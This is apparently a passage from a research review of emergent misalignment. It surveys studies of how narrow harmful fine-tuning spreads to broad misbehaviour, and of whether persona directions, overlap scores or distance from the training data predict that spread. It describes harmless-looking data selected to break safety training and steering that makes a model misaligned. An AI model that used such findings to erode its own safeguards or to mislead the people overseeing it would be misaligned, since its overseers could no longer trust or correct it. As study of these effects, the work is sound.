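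They identify the sensitive directions using the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights affects the model's probabilities for its safe answers. The directions with the largest values are the alignment-sensitive ones. For a small weight update Δθ, the loss of alignment is approximately ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, so an update reduces alignment more the further it moves the weights along these directions.

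Springer and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can start at right angles to the directions in which changing the weights harms safety, then turn towards them. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. The fine-tuning loss is −a − ab, and safety depends only on b. At the start, the gradient involves only a, so a first-order check would not detect the danger. But as a grows, the ab term makes training increase b too. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2. If the damage to safety is proportional to b², it grows with t⁴, so training for twice as long does about sixteen times the damage. Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form for early training, assuming that the starting model is already optimal on the safety task and that the curvature turns updates towards the sensitive directions. If the gradient overlaps with those directions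 from the start, the damage grows with t² instead.

Gradients measured before fine-tuning could look harmless even when the training goes on to cause unwanted behaviour, so any forecast based on them could be wrong. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) supports part of this, reporting that training examples whose gradients conflict with safety are sufficient to break it, but not necessary. In its account, harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupts the late layers that turn this representation into a refusal. If so, two models could have very similar activations for a harmful request and respond to it differently.

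In their main experiments, Springer and colleagues tested an Overlap Score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, rather than the fourth-power law. They computed the score for each weight matrix after compressing the update with a random projection. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. Another language model then rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

Training all of Llama's weights raised its average rating from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77 with harmless datasets, to 3.65 with bad medical advice, to 3.82 with risky financial advice and to 4.51 with openly harmful data. The Overlap Score separated the harmless datasets from the dangerous ones, except for a set of 100 ordinary instruction examples selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. This set raised Llama's rating to 3.70, but its Overlap Score was not clearly different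 from those of the harmless sets.

The grouping also hides a weakness in the Qwen results. A set of 100 school mathematics problems, classed as harmless, raised Qwen's rating from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.86 for bad medical advice. A score that places the mathematics set well within the harmless group does not reflect most of that rise. With low-rank adapters, the Overlap Score did not clearly track harmfulness in either model. Springer and colleagues suspect that adapters introduce new dominant directions, which would make the sensitivity measured in the original model less relevant.

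Like any measure of weight updates, the score can be computed only after training. It also grows with the size of the update. A dataset that moves the weights twice as far in the same direction scores four times as high. This is appropriate for estimating damage, but part of the score's success may reflect how much the model changed rather than where it changed. The ratings also measure compliance with harmful requests, which the jailbroken control showed is a different effect from emergent misalignment.

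### Tests on harmless tasks

If shared structure governs transfer in general, it should also govern transfer between harmless tasks. Three studies from 2026 compare internal geometry with transfer on such tasks, and their results conflict.

The least favourable result comes from *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model separately on 15 tasks. Each task was one player's role in one of nine games, such as giving clues in Taboo or describing a grid of characters for another player to draw. The researchers had every fine-tuned model play every role. They also compared the models' weight updates by measuring the overlap between the subspaces spanned by their top five input directions at 96 places in the network.

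Updates for two roles in the same game had an average overlap of 0.406, compared with 0.239 for different games and an expected 0.0015 for random subspaces. The overlap therefore identifies which game a model trained on, but it was much less informative about transfer, judging by the five pairs the paper describes in detail. The last two columns give the change in game score from the original model, in points out of 100.

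| Task A | Task B | Overlap | Effect on B of training on A | Effect on A of training on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a grid to draw | Checking whether two grids match | 0.447 | +10.0 | +6.9 |
| Giving clues in Taboo | Guessing in Taboo | 0.357 | −13.3 | −12.5 |
| Describing a grid to draw | Describing one grid among several | 0.165 | +20.0 | −12.9 |
| Checking whether two grids match | Picking out the described grid | 0.133 | +5.0 | −15.0 |
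| Describing a grid to draw | Picking out the described grid | 0.127 | 0.0 | +3.7 |

Of the two pairs with high overlap, the grid tasks help each other and the Taboo roles harm each other. This is expected, since overlap has no sign and so cannot show whether an effect will be helpful or harmful. A more serious problem for overlap as a predictor is that the largest gain, 20 points, and the largest loss, 15 points, both occur in pairs with low overlap. In two of the pairs, training also helps in one direction and harms in the other, which no symmetric measure can capture.

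Momentè and colleagues conclude that similarity between updates is not enough to infer transfer. Their evidence is five selected pairs out of a possible 105, which is thin support for a claim about the whole set but enough to show that high overlap can accompany either help or harm. The measure covers only the input side of the updates, one of the two factors in the gradient formula, and a game score is only distantly related to the output in that formula. Training on a role did not reliably help that role the most. Performance at giving clues in the game Codenames improved by 27 points after training on that role, but by 44 after training a model to pick out a described grid.

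In *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a robot-control model on each of ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO-Spatial benchmark. Most of what each copy learned was in a small component of the network, particularly in one vector that the component adds to the activations. The researchers compared the changes in this vector between tasks using absolute cosine similarity.

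For each task, they measured how much each of the ten trained copies improved, then tested whether tasks with similar vector changes also had similar patterns of improvement, rather than correlating vector similarity directly with the amount of transfer. The rank correlation averaged 0.504 over the ten tasks and ranged from 0.224 to 0.794. The paper's introduction gives only the highest value. Each correlation rests on nine comparisons, so a single value would have to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. All ten correlations are positive, which is stronger evidence, but they are not independent because each pair of tasks counts twice.

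Forecasting transfer requires knowing whether training on one task helps another, but this test measures whether both tasks benefit from the same training. That can happen even when training on one doesn't help the other. The result is therefore good evidence that the geometry reflects relations between the tasks, but only indirect evidence that similar updates mean more transfer from A to B.

The largest of the three tests concerns subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave a teacher model an instruction such as "My favorite color is emerald" and had it generate sequences of numbers. They trained a student, a copy of the same model, on the numbers alone, and then asked it for its favourite colour. To measure transfer from trait z to trait z′, they divided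 the student's probability of answering z′ after training by its probability before training, and averaged the log of this ratio.

Training a model on data from a teacher model with one trait often strengthens related traits too. For example, training on data from a teacher with the trait "emerald" could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 75 per cent of 900 combinations of teacher trait and experimental condition, at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

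To compare transfer with internal structure, Zhao and Zhong used one model with 7 billion parameters and 30 traits in each of four families (colours, cities, animals and trees). They trained the students in three ways, giving twelve settings, each with a 30-by-30 table of transfer. Before computing any correlation, they removed the row and column averages so that a trait could not score well merely because it spreads easily or because students pick it up easily. Overlap studies often lack this kind of correction for common structure.

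One internal measure is the cosine between two directions in activation space. The first is the shift that the teacher's instruction causes in the activations just before the model writes its numbers. The second is a direction that, when added to the activations, makes the model name z′ as its favourite. Across the twelve settings, the correlation between this cosine and transfer ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. Another internal measure, the steering measure, is how much the untrained student's answers change when the first direction is added to its activations. Its correlation with transfer ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. The best behavioural measure, based on how similarly two instructions shift the probabilities of the numbers, had correlations from 0.28 to 0.72. The steering measure had a higher correlation than the behavioural one in all twelve settings. The cosine's correlation was higher than the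 behavioural measure's in ten settings, equal in one and lower in one.

These are the best results for the general idea among the three studies, and all the measures are available before any student is trained. The cosine accounts for between less than a tenth and about two thirds of the variation in transfer. The correlations include the 30 entries in each table where z and z′ are the same trait, which do not show spread to another trait. When Zhao and Zhong left these out in an experiment on colours, the correlation at the end of training was 0.74 for the steering measure and 0.50 for the behavioural one, so the relation does not depend on those entries.

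The advantage of looking inside the model also depends on which directions are compared. Zhao and Zhong also tried the cosine similarity between the direction that makes the model name a trait and the direction that makes it produce the number most closely associated with the teacher's trait. Its correlation with transfer ranged from −0.04 to 0.21.

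## The view that unwanted behaviours share one internal direction

If training on insecure code and training on bad medical advice both shift a model's activations in the same direction, training on either should also bring out the bad behaviour that the other would produce. In the gradient formula, the two datasets may have very different inputs and still push a layer's output the same way. Forecasting a behaviour would then require knowing only how far training moves the model in that direction and how strongly the direction influences the behaviour.

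*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* suggests why narrow training would find such a direction. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character reduces the training error by making the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. Nadaf describes this process as the model inferring who is writing. Competently written bad advice is evidence of a reckless author, and the model uses its estimate of the author on every subject. This would explain the result of the teaching control in the insecure-code experiment, because a request for vulnerable code to use in a course gives the model no reason to infer a malicious author.

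The rival account is that training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour. This account does not require any common structure before training starts.

### The same direction in separately trained models

The best-known evidence for a common direction comes from Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They extracted a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model and found that ablating it in models trained on other harmful data made those models less misaligned. Li and colleagues report that the directions from different models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

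The ablation result is more important than the cosine similarity. A direction taken from a model trained on bad medical advice will contain some medical content, and a high cosine could come from the style or length of the answers. But if removing that direction also suppresses misalignment in a model trained on financial advice, the direction must include something the second model uses. The ablation leaves the weights fixed, so it is better evidence about how misaligned models produce their answers than about why training made them misaligned.

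*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) compares internal directions across six fine-tuned models. The directions for harmful behaviour in the models trained on legal and security data had a cosine similarity of 0.81. The directions for how the models assess themselves were less consistent, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 between the legal and security models but only 0.13 between the models trained on risky financial advice and insecure code.

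Nadaf's comparison has a better baseline. It uses three published adapters for the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. Nadaf measured how each adapter shifts the model's activations, removed a common component from the three shifts, and computed a "sharing index" of how closely the remainders point in the same direction. The index was 0.90 overall and ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 across the 24 layers measured.

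The chance level for random directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space is about 0.014. That baseline is too low here, because removing a common component from three shifts leaves their remainders correlated even when they share nothing else. Random adapters put through the same procedure scored 0.11, and the gap between that and 0.90 is far too large for the procedure to explain.

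However, the random adapters were untrained. The index therefore does not show how much similarity three harmless advice datasets would produce, and that control is needed to attribute the similarity to harm. The three datasets tested also come from the same research group and all consist of bad advice, so a high score for them is weak evidence about insecure code.

Arturi and colleagues (2025) provide the corresponding evidence for weights with the shared subspace of weight updates described earlier. They also blended the weights of models trained on different harmful tasks and found that the blends stayed coherent and misaligned. If the tasks relied on incompatible changes, some of the blends should have broken down. Blending is a fairly weak test, though, because each blend still contains each model's update at reduced strength.

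### Blocking the subspace and adding it

If training spreads misbehaviour through an existing structure, blocking that structure during training should stop the spread. Nadaf tested this with the persona subspaces described earlier, which come from the ordinary chat model. Nadaf fixed them in advance, so misaligned models could not influence the choice of directions.

The experiment removed a four-dimensional subspace from the activations at each of three layers, on every pass through the network, while the model trained on bad advice. This reduced the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension gave a rate of 27.5 per cent.

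Nadaf then added the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice. The share of misaligned answers rose with the dose, from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent, while at least 98 per cent of answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment at any dose. This comes closer to showing cause and effect than any other evidence for a common structure, because the subspace came first and both interventions had a control.

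In the blocking experiment, the model also stopped giving bad advice on the subject it was training on, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0. A model that has not learned the bad behaviour on task A has nothing to transfer to task B, so the experiment cannot show that the subspace is specifically responsible for the spread of misbehaviour. Nadaf adds that this score and the score for spread are not independent, because both come from the same alignment scale. Anything that raises alignment ratings everywhere will lower both.

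Giving reckless medical advice may be one instance of a general recklessness, so that a model can't do it without being reckless in general. That would fit the single-direction view well. Alternatively, the intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character. Nadaf has a test of whether a model can still write a convincing villain, but did not run it on this model.

Two other results limit what the subspace can explain. Removing it from a model that had already become misaligned eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment, so either a trained model has other ways of producing misaligned answers or removal at that stage is less effective. When training was prevented from updating the weights along the subspace, 26.6 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7 per cent without the restriction. The misaligned behaviour depends on the subspace, but the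 weight changes that cause the behaviour seem to lie mostly outside it.

Arturi and colleagues report a shared subspace of weight updates, rather than a shared direction in activations. Nadaf interprets the two as views of the same thing but has not measured any overlap between them.

### Shared attention heads

Two models with similar activations may compute them in different ways. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared mechanisms in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the misalignment direction.

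The researchers tested 368 heads in each model and kept the top five. Three heads appeared in all three lists. If the lists were chosen independently at random, all three would share about 0.001 heads on average. Like random subspaces, this baseline is too easy to beat, because some heads may have a large effect in any fine-tuned copy. A better baseline would be to rank the heads of a model trained on sound advice in the same way.

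Then, while each model generated its answers, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Five selected heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, and their figures are averages over ten sets. The selected heads clearly matter for the financial and sports models. For the medical model, more than half of the misalignment remained, and the advantage over random heads was only 10.6 percentage points. The test used nine questions with 16 answers each, so the rates are rough.

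The same replacement barely changed the preferences of a model trained on sound medical advice, which suggests that the heads' effect is specific to the harmful training. However, the example answers used to find the directions all came from the medical model, so any peculiarities of its writing could have made the three directions look more alike than they are.

### From finance to medicine and back

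Nadaf also measured training transfer between two of the advice domains, using the change in a margin. This margin is the log-probability a model assigns to a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length. Training on financial advice raised the margin on medical questions by 51 nats (units of natural logarithm), but training on medical advice raised it on financial questions by only 11.

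The margin adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so a rise of 51 nats can reflect a small change per token. In a 200-token answer, it averages about a quarter of a nat per token, which makes each token of the misaligned answer about 29 per cent more likely relative to the aligned one. The test set is also small, with only 15 medical and 28 financial pairs of answers.

Subspace overlap gives the same score in both directions, so it cannot predict both 51 and 11. That need not make it useless. Some training sets may spread misbehaviour widely whatever the test, and some test questions may be easy to influence whatever the training. Transfer could then have three parts:

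T(A→B) = u(A) + v(B) + g(A, B),

where u is how strongly training on A affects other tasks in general, v is how easily any training affects B, and g is specific to the pair. If g is symmetric, it cancels when one subtracts T(B→A) from T(A→B), and the whole difference of 40 nats comes from u and v. Overlap could still predict g.

Testing whether only u and v cause the asymmetry requires at least three domains. If they do, the differences D(A, B) = T(A→B) − T(B→A) must satisfy D(A, C) = D(A, B) + D(B, C). A clear failure of that equation would mean that the pair-specific part is asymmetric, in which case no symmetric overlap score could capture it. Nadaf could not include sports, because the test set had no sports questions.

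Haseeb and Tahir found a similar-looking asymmetry that has a simpler explanation. They transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another and measured how much of the second model's own effect this restored. Heads from the financial model restored 110 per cent of the effect in the medical model, while heads from the medical model restored only 59 per cent in the financial one. But these percentages are relative to the heads' own effect on the preference for misaligned answers, which was 0.057 in the medical model and 0.120 in the financial one. In absolute terms, the financial heads added 0.058 in the medical model and the medical heads added 0.070 in the financial one, so the transfer was roughly equal and slightly stronger from the medical model to the financial one.

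### From a direction to a forecast

Persona vectors are a direct attempt to apply this view. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues find a direction in activation space for a named character trait and use it to monitor and control the trait. Hunter, in a 2025 draft on the forum LessWrong, credits them with showing that these vectors carry over between datasets that cause emergent misalignment. In principle, a developer could measure how far fine-tuning has shifted a model along such a vector or, before training, search the data for answers that lie far along it.

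A forecast made before training works only if the direction already exists. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that it does, at least for the four traits examined. Directions extracted early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, could steer the finished chat model towards the same traits. Nadaf extracted the persona subspace only from a finished chat model, so could not tell when it formed.

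*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looks for directions without naming a trait first. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, and compares these features before and after fine-tuning. Among the models tested, one feature perfectly separated the misaligned versions of GPT-4o from the aligned ones. This "toxic persona" feature responds to speech by morally questionable characters. When only 5 per cent of the training data were bad, the model still scored zero on the misalignment test, but the feature was already clearly more active. This gave an early warning, because models trained with more bad data did become misaligned.

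In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with just one of these features made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned.

Telling misaligned models from aligned ones is easier than forecasting which behaviours will appear. Nadaf tried something closer to a forecast, using the first step of fine-tuning to predict how much the margin on each group of test questions would later change. The correlations were between 0.77 and 0.80 over training runs of up to 375 steps.

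Most of the method's success has little to do with misalignment. It worked almost as well for insecure code presented as teaching material, because margins change more on some questions than on others under either kind of training. After 50 steps, margins had risen by about 39 nats on average for the ordinary insecure code and 34 for the teaching version. A judge rated between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of the models' written answers as misaligned after training on ordinary insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8.0 per cent after training on the teaching version. Betley and colleagues found the reverse. In terms of T(A→B), the method predicted the change after harmful training but not how that change differed from the one in the control, the teaching version.

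Behaviour alone can provide a competing forecast. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on bad advice or sycophantic answers, varied the training settings, and compared the rate of the behaviour in the training domain with the rates in other domains. They converted each rate p to its probit, z, the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. The points fell close to a straight line:

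z_other ≈ α + β × z_trained.

R² was at least 0.9 for ten pairs of domains with unsafe advice and four pairs with sycophancy. When the line was fitted to four models and used to predict the fifth, the median R² fell to 0.67 for unsafe advice but was still 0.94 for sycophancy. The forecast requires no access to activations, but it does require measuring a trained model's behaviour in the training domain.

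If medical and sports advice shared a single internal direction, plotting the probit for sports advice against the probit for medical advice would produce a straight line. Suppose that training moves a model a distance t along the direction, and that the probits for medical and sports advice rise linearly with t, as a + bt and c + dt. Eliminating t gives a line with slope d/b. Many separate habits that grow at the same pace would also produce a straight line, so the line does not prove that there is a shared direction.

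The slopes allow a sharper test of whether only t matters, regardless of which dataset produced it. If so, the slope is d/b after training on medical advice and b/d after training on sports advice, so their product is 1. For OLMo-3-7B, Mukherjee and colleagues report slopes of 0.82 and 0.16, whose product is 0.13. Noise lowers both slopes, and OLMo is an extreme case, since the slope from sports to medicine was between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other four models. Still, the gap suggests that training teaches a model something about the training domain on top of any general tendency.

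Training only the last three layers also gave a lower slope than training only the first three in all ten pairs with unsafe advice. For example, the slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. Two models could therefore give unsafe medical advice equally often but differ in how often they give unsafe do-it-yourself advice, which should not happen if both behaviours depend only on t.

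### Evidence against a single direction

Soligo and colleagues themselves found a result that fits the view poorly. A single rank-1 adapter can cause misalignment by adding a multiple of one direction to the activations, yet the cosine similarity between that direction and the usual misalignment direction was only 0.04. Later layers probably turn the added direction into the usual one. If so, different causes of misalignment eventually produce the common direction, and comparing only the causes could miss the connection.

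Unwanted behaviour also seems to involve more than one internal direction. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies ten features that control misalignment, several of them related to sarcasm. Their directions are more similar to each other than random directions are, but they are not equivalent. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature makes it recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire does make it less accurate. Different training sets activate different mixtures of these features and produce different kinds of misbehaviour. A small subspace, such as the four-dimensional one that Nadaf used, can accommodate this variety more easily than a single direction can.

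Hunter goes further and argues that there are several independent mechanisms. The draft compares steering vectors from six fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which fall into three groups. The vectors from two models trained separately on bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.853. The similarity was 0.746 between the finance and sports models, and 0.412 between a model trained on malicious answers and one trained on helpful but profane answers. Between groups, the similarities were close to zero or negative, including −0.235 for medicine and profanity.

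The draft attributes 60 to 80 per cent of the similarity to a shared component in its introduction, but rejects that component in its results. Each model's vector came from the layer that steered that model best, and angles between directions from different layers are hard to interpret. The models trained on profanity became aggressive but remained mostly helpful, so it is unsurprising that their direction differs from that of models giving dangerous medical advice.

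The gap between medicine and finance is harder to dismiss. Nadaf found that adapters from the same research group, trained on the same kinds of advice, shift activations almost identically. The two studies used different base models and different ways of extracting directions, and neither shows which difference explains the disagreement. Li and colleagues found that directions from code datasets do not match those from advice.

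Hunter's steering results are also evidence against using cosines as a predictor. Vectors from the profanity and malicious models were 57 to 64 per cent effective at steering the medical, finance and sports models, even though they were nearly at right angles to the medical vectors. Vectors from the medical, finance and sports models were only 12 to 15 per cent effective at steering the profanity and malicious models.

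Another objection is that the common shift may be an effect of fine-tuning in general. Nadaf trained the same model on bad data from four domains and, separately, on the same quantity of harmless data from four domains. The bad data raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats, and the harmless data raised it by 115.2, about 90 per cent as much. Yet 26.9 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on the bad data, compared with 1.0 per cent after training on the harmless data. The part of the shift that produces misaligned behaviour may therefore be small, and a study that compares only harmful fine-tunes could mistake the rest for shared misalignment.

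If all misbehaviour depended on one direction, discouraging movement along it should prevent the misbehaviour. Nadaf cites two attempts that failed. Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a trait direction during training, and the model learned to express the trait along other directions. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during training, and its misalignment rate rose from 24 to 51 per cent, though they ran the experiment only once. Nadaf argues that removing a subspace completely differs from penalising or opposing it, and reports that misalignment did not return after complete removal, even when the model went through the data a second time.

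## The view that transfer follows closeness to the training data

Li and colleagues argue that whether a misaligned model answers a question harmfully or sensibly depends on how close the question lies to the training data in the original model. A shared direction alone does not explain this variation. The activation factor in the gradient formula gives some reason to expect closeness to matter. If they are right, a developer could predict where misbehaviour will appear before doing any harmful training.

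### Measuring distance before training

Li and colleagues tested the idea in 12 settings, each a combination of a model and a training set. They used six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The procedure in each setting was as follows:

1. Run the original model on the training prompts, record the activation at the last token of each prompt in a chosen layer, and average these activations. The average is the centroid of the training data.
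2. Run the original model on 822 test prompts and record the same activation for each. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The team started with 2,000 and kept those that a small model, under instruction to be evil, could answer in a clearly evil way.
3. Compute each test prompt's distance from the centroid, defined as 1 minus the cosine between the two activations.
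4. Fine-tune the model, let it answer the test prompts, and have another language model, GPT-5.4, rate each answer for evilness from 0 to 100.
5. Sort the prompts by distance, divide them into bins of up to 20, and average the evilness within each bin. Then compute the Spearman correlation between distance and evilness across the bins. This correlation compares rankings, so −1 would mean that evilness falls with every step away from the centroid.

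The correlation averaged −0.73 over the 12 settings. It was only −0.07 for the original models' answers, so the prompts near the centroid were not simply ones that already drew bad answers from those models.

### What the correlation can support

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation across the bins was −0.72, but averaging over 20 prompts in each bin removes most of the variation between them, which makes the correlation much stronger than it would be for single prompts. If evilness declines in a straight line with distance, with the same scatter everywhere, a correlation of about −0.22 across single prompts would be enough to produce that figure. Distance would then account for only 5 per cent of the variation in evilness between prompts. Part of the remaining variation is noise in the answers and ratings that no method could predict. Even so, the result is better suited to choosing groups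 of prompts to test than to forecasting the answer to any one of them.

The published figure also uses the best layer for each model, which makes the correlation look a little stronger. Choosing the best layer can't explain much of the correlation, however, because the negative correlation appears in many layers, and with about 42 bins, unrelated quantities would typically have a correlation of around 0.16 in either direction.

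The ratings are a bigger worry. On 200 answers, GPT-5.4's scores correlated at 0.60 with human scores. Random errors would mostly cancel out within a bin, but errors that depend on the kind of prompt would not. For example, if GPT-5.4 rated careless advice as more evil than a person would, answers to prompts close to an advice dataset would look worse than they are.

Open-ended prompts, such as requests for advice, also leave more room for harm than narrow ones, such as requests to translate a sentence. Li and colleagues rated the test prompts for open-endedness and found that the more open-ended ones lay closer to the medical, financial and sports data. In the eight of the 12 settings that use those three datasets, the apparent effect of distance may therefore be partly due to open-endedness.

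The insecure-code data showed no strong relation of this kind. The four models trained on those data still had correlations between −0.64 and −0.86 on the full set of 2,000 prompts, so these models are the best evidence for the view.

Even in those four, the result depends on how one defines distance. In Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code, straight-line distance reversed the correlation, with more evil answers further from the centroid. Gemma's activations all point in nearly the same direction but differ greatly in length, so straight-line distance mostly reflects length. Li and colleagues prefer the cosine because it ignores length, but length itself had a correlation of 0.75 with evilness across the bins. They leave the reason for future work.

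They also used distance to test the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona. They took the original versions of the same four models and either told them to be evil or showed them eight evil answers as examples. They reasoned that if fine-tuning simply installed an evil persona, these prompted models should show the same pattern as the fine-tuned ones. The table gives the correlation between distance and evilness in each case.

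| Model | Trained on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a general evil persona is not a full explanation. The average correlation for their models told to be evil is −0.08, but the models varied widely. In Olmo, the instruction produced almost the same correlation as training, while in Gemma it produced a strong correlation of the opposite sign. Prompting and training can therefore distribute misbehaviour differently, but this does not rule out a persona. A model that infers a reckless author, as Nadaf proposes, might do so more confidently on prompts that resemble its training data.

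### The same content in another format

If closeness matters, changing the form of the training data should change the result even when the content stays the same. Li and colleagues tested this by rewriting datasets in a different form. One dataset contains unpopular aesthetic preferences. In the chat version, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and the assistant says it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns the same sentence. They also rewrote bad medical advice as code in a similar way, and insecure code as advice.

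The code versions caused less misalignment than the advice and chat versions in every model and dataset tested, with an average drop of 52.5 per cent. Closeness could explain this, since the test questions are ordinary chat questions and chat data lie nearer to them. But code may also be a poor medium for teaching any kind of misbehaviour. Test questions in code format would help to decide between these explanations, because if closeness matters, the models trained on code should then show more misalignment than the others. Betley and colleagues found that insecure-code models misbehave more when they have to answer as Python code, which is some evidence for closeness.

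Format also affects the misalignment direction. The evidence that different models share this direction came from the three advice datasets. Li and colleagues found that these datasets clustered together in the original model's activations, far from the code data, so they extracted directions from models trained on data outside the cluster. In Olmo, the average cosine similarity across layers was 0.77 between the medical and financial models, 0.18 between the financial and insecure-code models, and −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code models.

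In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from dangerous medical advice had a similarity of 0.80 with the one from odd aesthetic preferences, but only 0.46 with the one from the same medical advice written as code. Changing the subject altered the direction less than changing the format did, which weakens the claim that the direction represents harmfulness. Part of what the advice models share may be the way a chat answer is written.

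Without ablation, 4.48 per cent of the medical Olmo model's answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction cut this to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28 per cent. If all misbehaviour shared a single direction, both ablations should have lowered the rate.

The increase is hard to explain on any view, because the two directions are almost at right angles and removing one should leave the other nearly intact. The code direction may carry something that the medical model needs to behave well, or disturbing that layer may do damage whatever the direction. Ablating a random direction in the same layer would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment covers only one pair of datasets in one model, so it refutes the universal claim but doesn't show how often transfer between directions fails.

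### Where distance stops working

Comparisons between different prompts cannot show that distance from the training data causes anything, because nearby prompts differ from distant ones in many other ways. A better test changes the activation while keeping the content fixed. Li and colleagues did this by adding one or a few random tokens to the end of the eight questions from the original study of emergent misalignment. They made 200 versions and sampled 30 answers to each. Although the added tokens were meaningless, a question's average evilness varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 between versions, depending on the model. They also tried 100 paraphrases.

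Distance from the training data hardly predicted these changes at all. The usual misalignment direction did better in some cases, but was unreliable. The team then fitted a direction v for the purpose. They took the original model's activation x for each of the 822 Chatbot Arena prompts, averaged over the tokens of its response, and subtracted the centroid μ of the training data. They then used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to find the v for which the score

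(x − μ) · v

best matches the trained model's evilness on those prompts. The table shows how well each method predicted evilness across versions of the same question. A good predictor would have a strongly negative value in the distance column and strongly positive values in the other two.

| Model and training data | Change to the question | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
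|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Random tokens | −0.06 | +0.34 | +0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.24 | +0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.12 | +0.69 | +0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.33 |

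The fitted direction was the best predictor in all six cases, but fitting it requires measuring the trained model's evilness on hundreds of prompts. It can therefore predict how an existing model will respond to new prompts, but it can't predict before training what a dataset will do to a model, which is the main attraction of using distance.

Moving the same question closer to the training data does not reliably make the answers worse, which weakens the view that closeness itself causes transfer. Distance may predict bad answers across different prompts because it reflects what kind of request each one is.

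### Predictions for single questions

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports one result about behaviour and another about closeness to the training data. The two results are easy to confuse, but neither covers both subjects.

In the behavioural experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice or insecure code, and scored 50 or 100 answers to each test question for harmlessness. They then predicted each question's average score from its activation before fine-tuning. To do this, they measured the activation along 150 random directions, squared the results, and fitted a linear model that drops unhelpful inputs. On questions held out of the fit, the predictions accounted for 22 to 52 per cent of the variance. Predicting scores for individual questions is a more demanding test than predicting the averages of bins, although averaging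 many answers per question also removes a good deal of noise.

The method never uses the training data, so it cannot show that closeness to those data matters. It may be detecting questions that invite harmful answers whatever the model has learned. This would correspond to v(B) in the earlier decomposition of transfer, which is how easily any training affects B. The same paper contains some evidence for this. On the two larger question sets, a question's score in the pretrained model, before any safety training, had an average correlation of about 0.30 with its score in the misaligned model. But the paper also reports that models trained on different datasets did not go wrong on exactly the same questions, so the training data may also matter.

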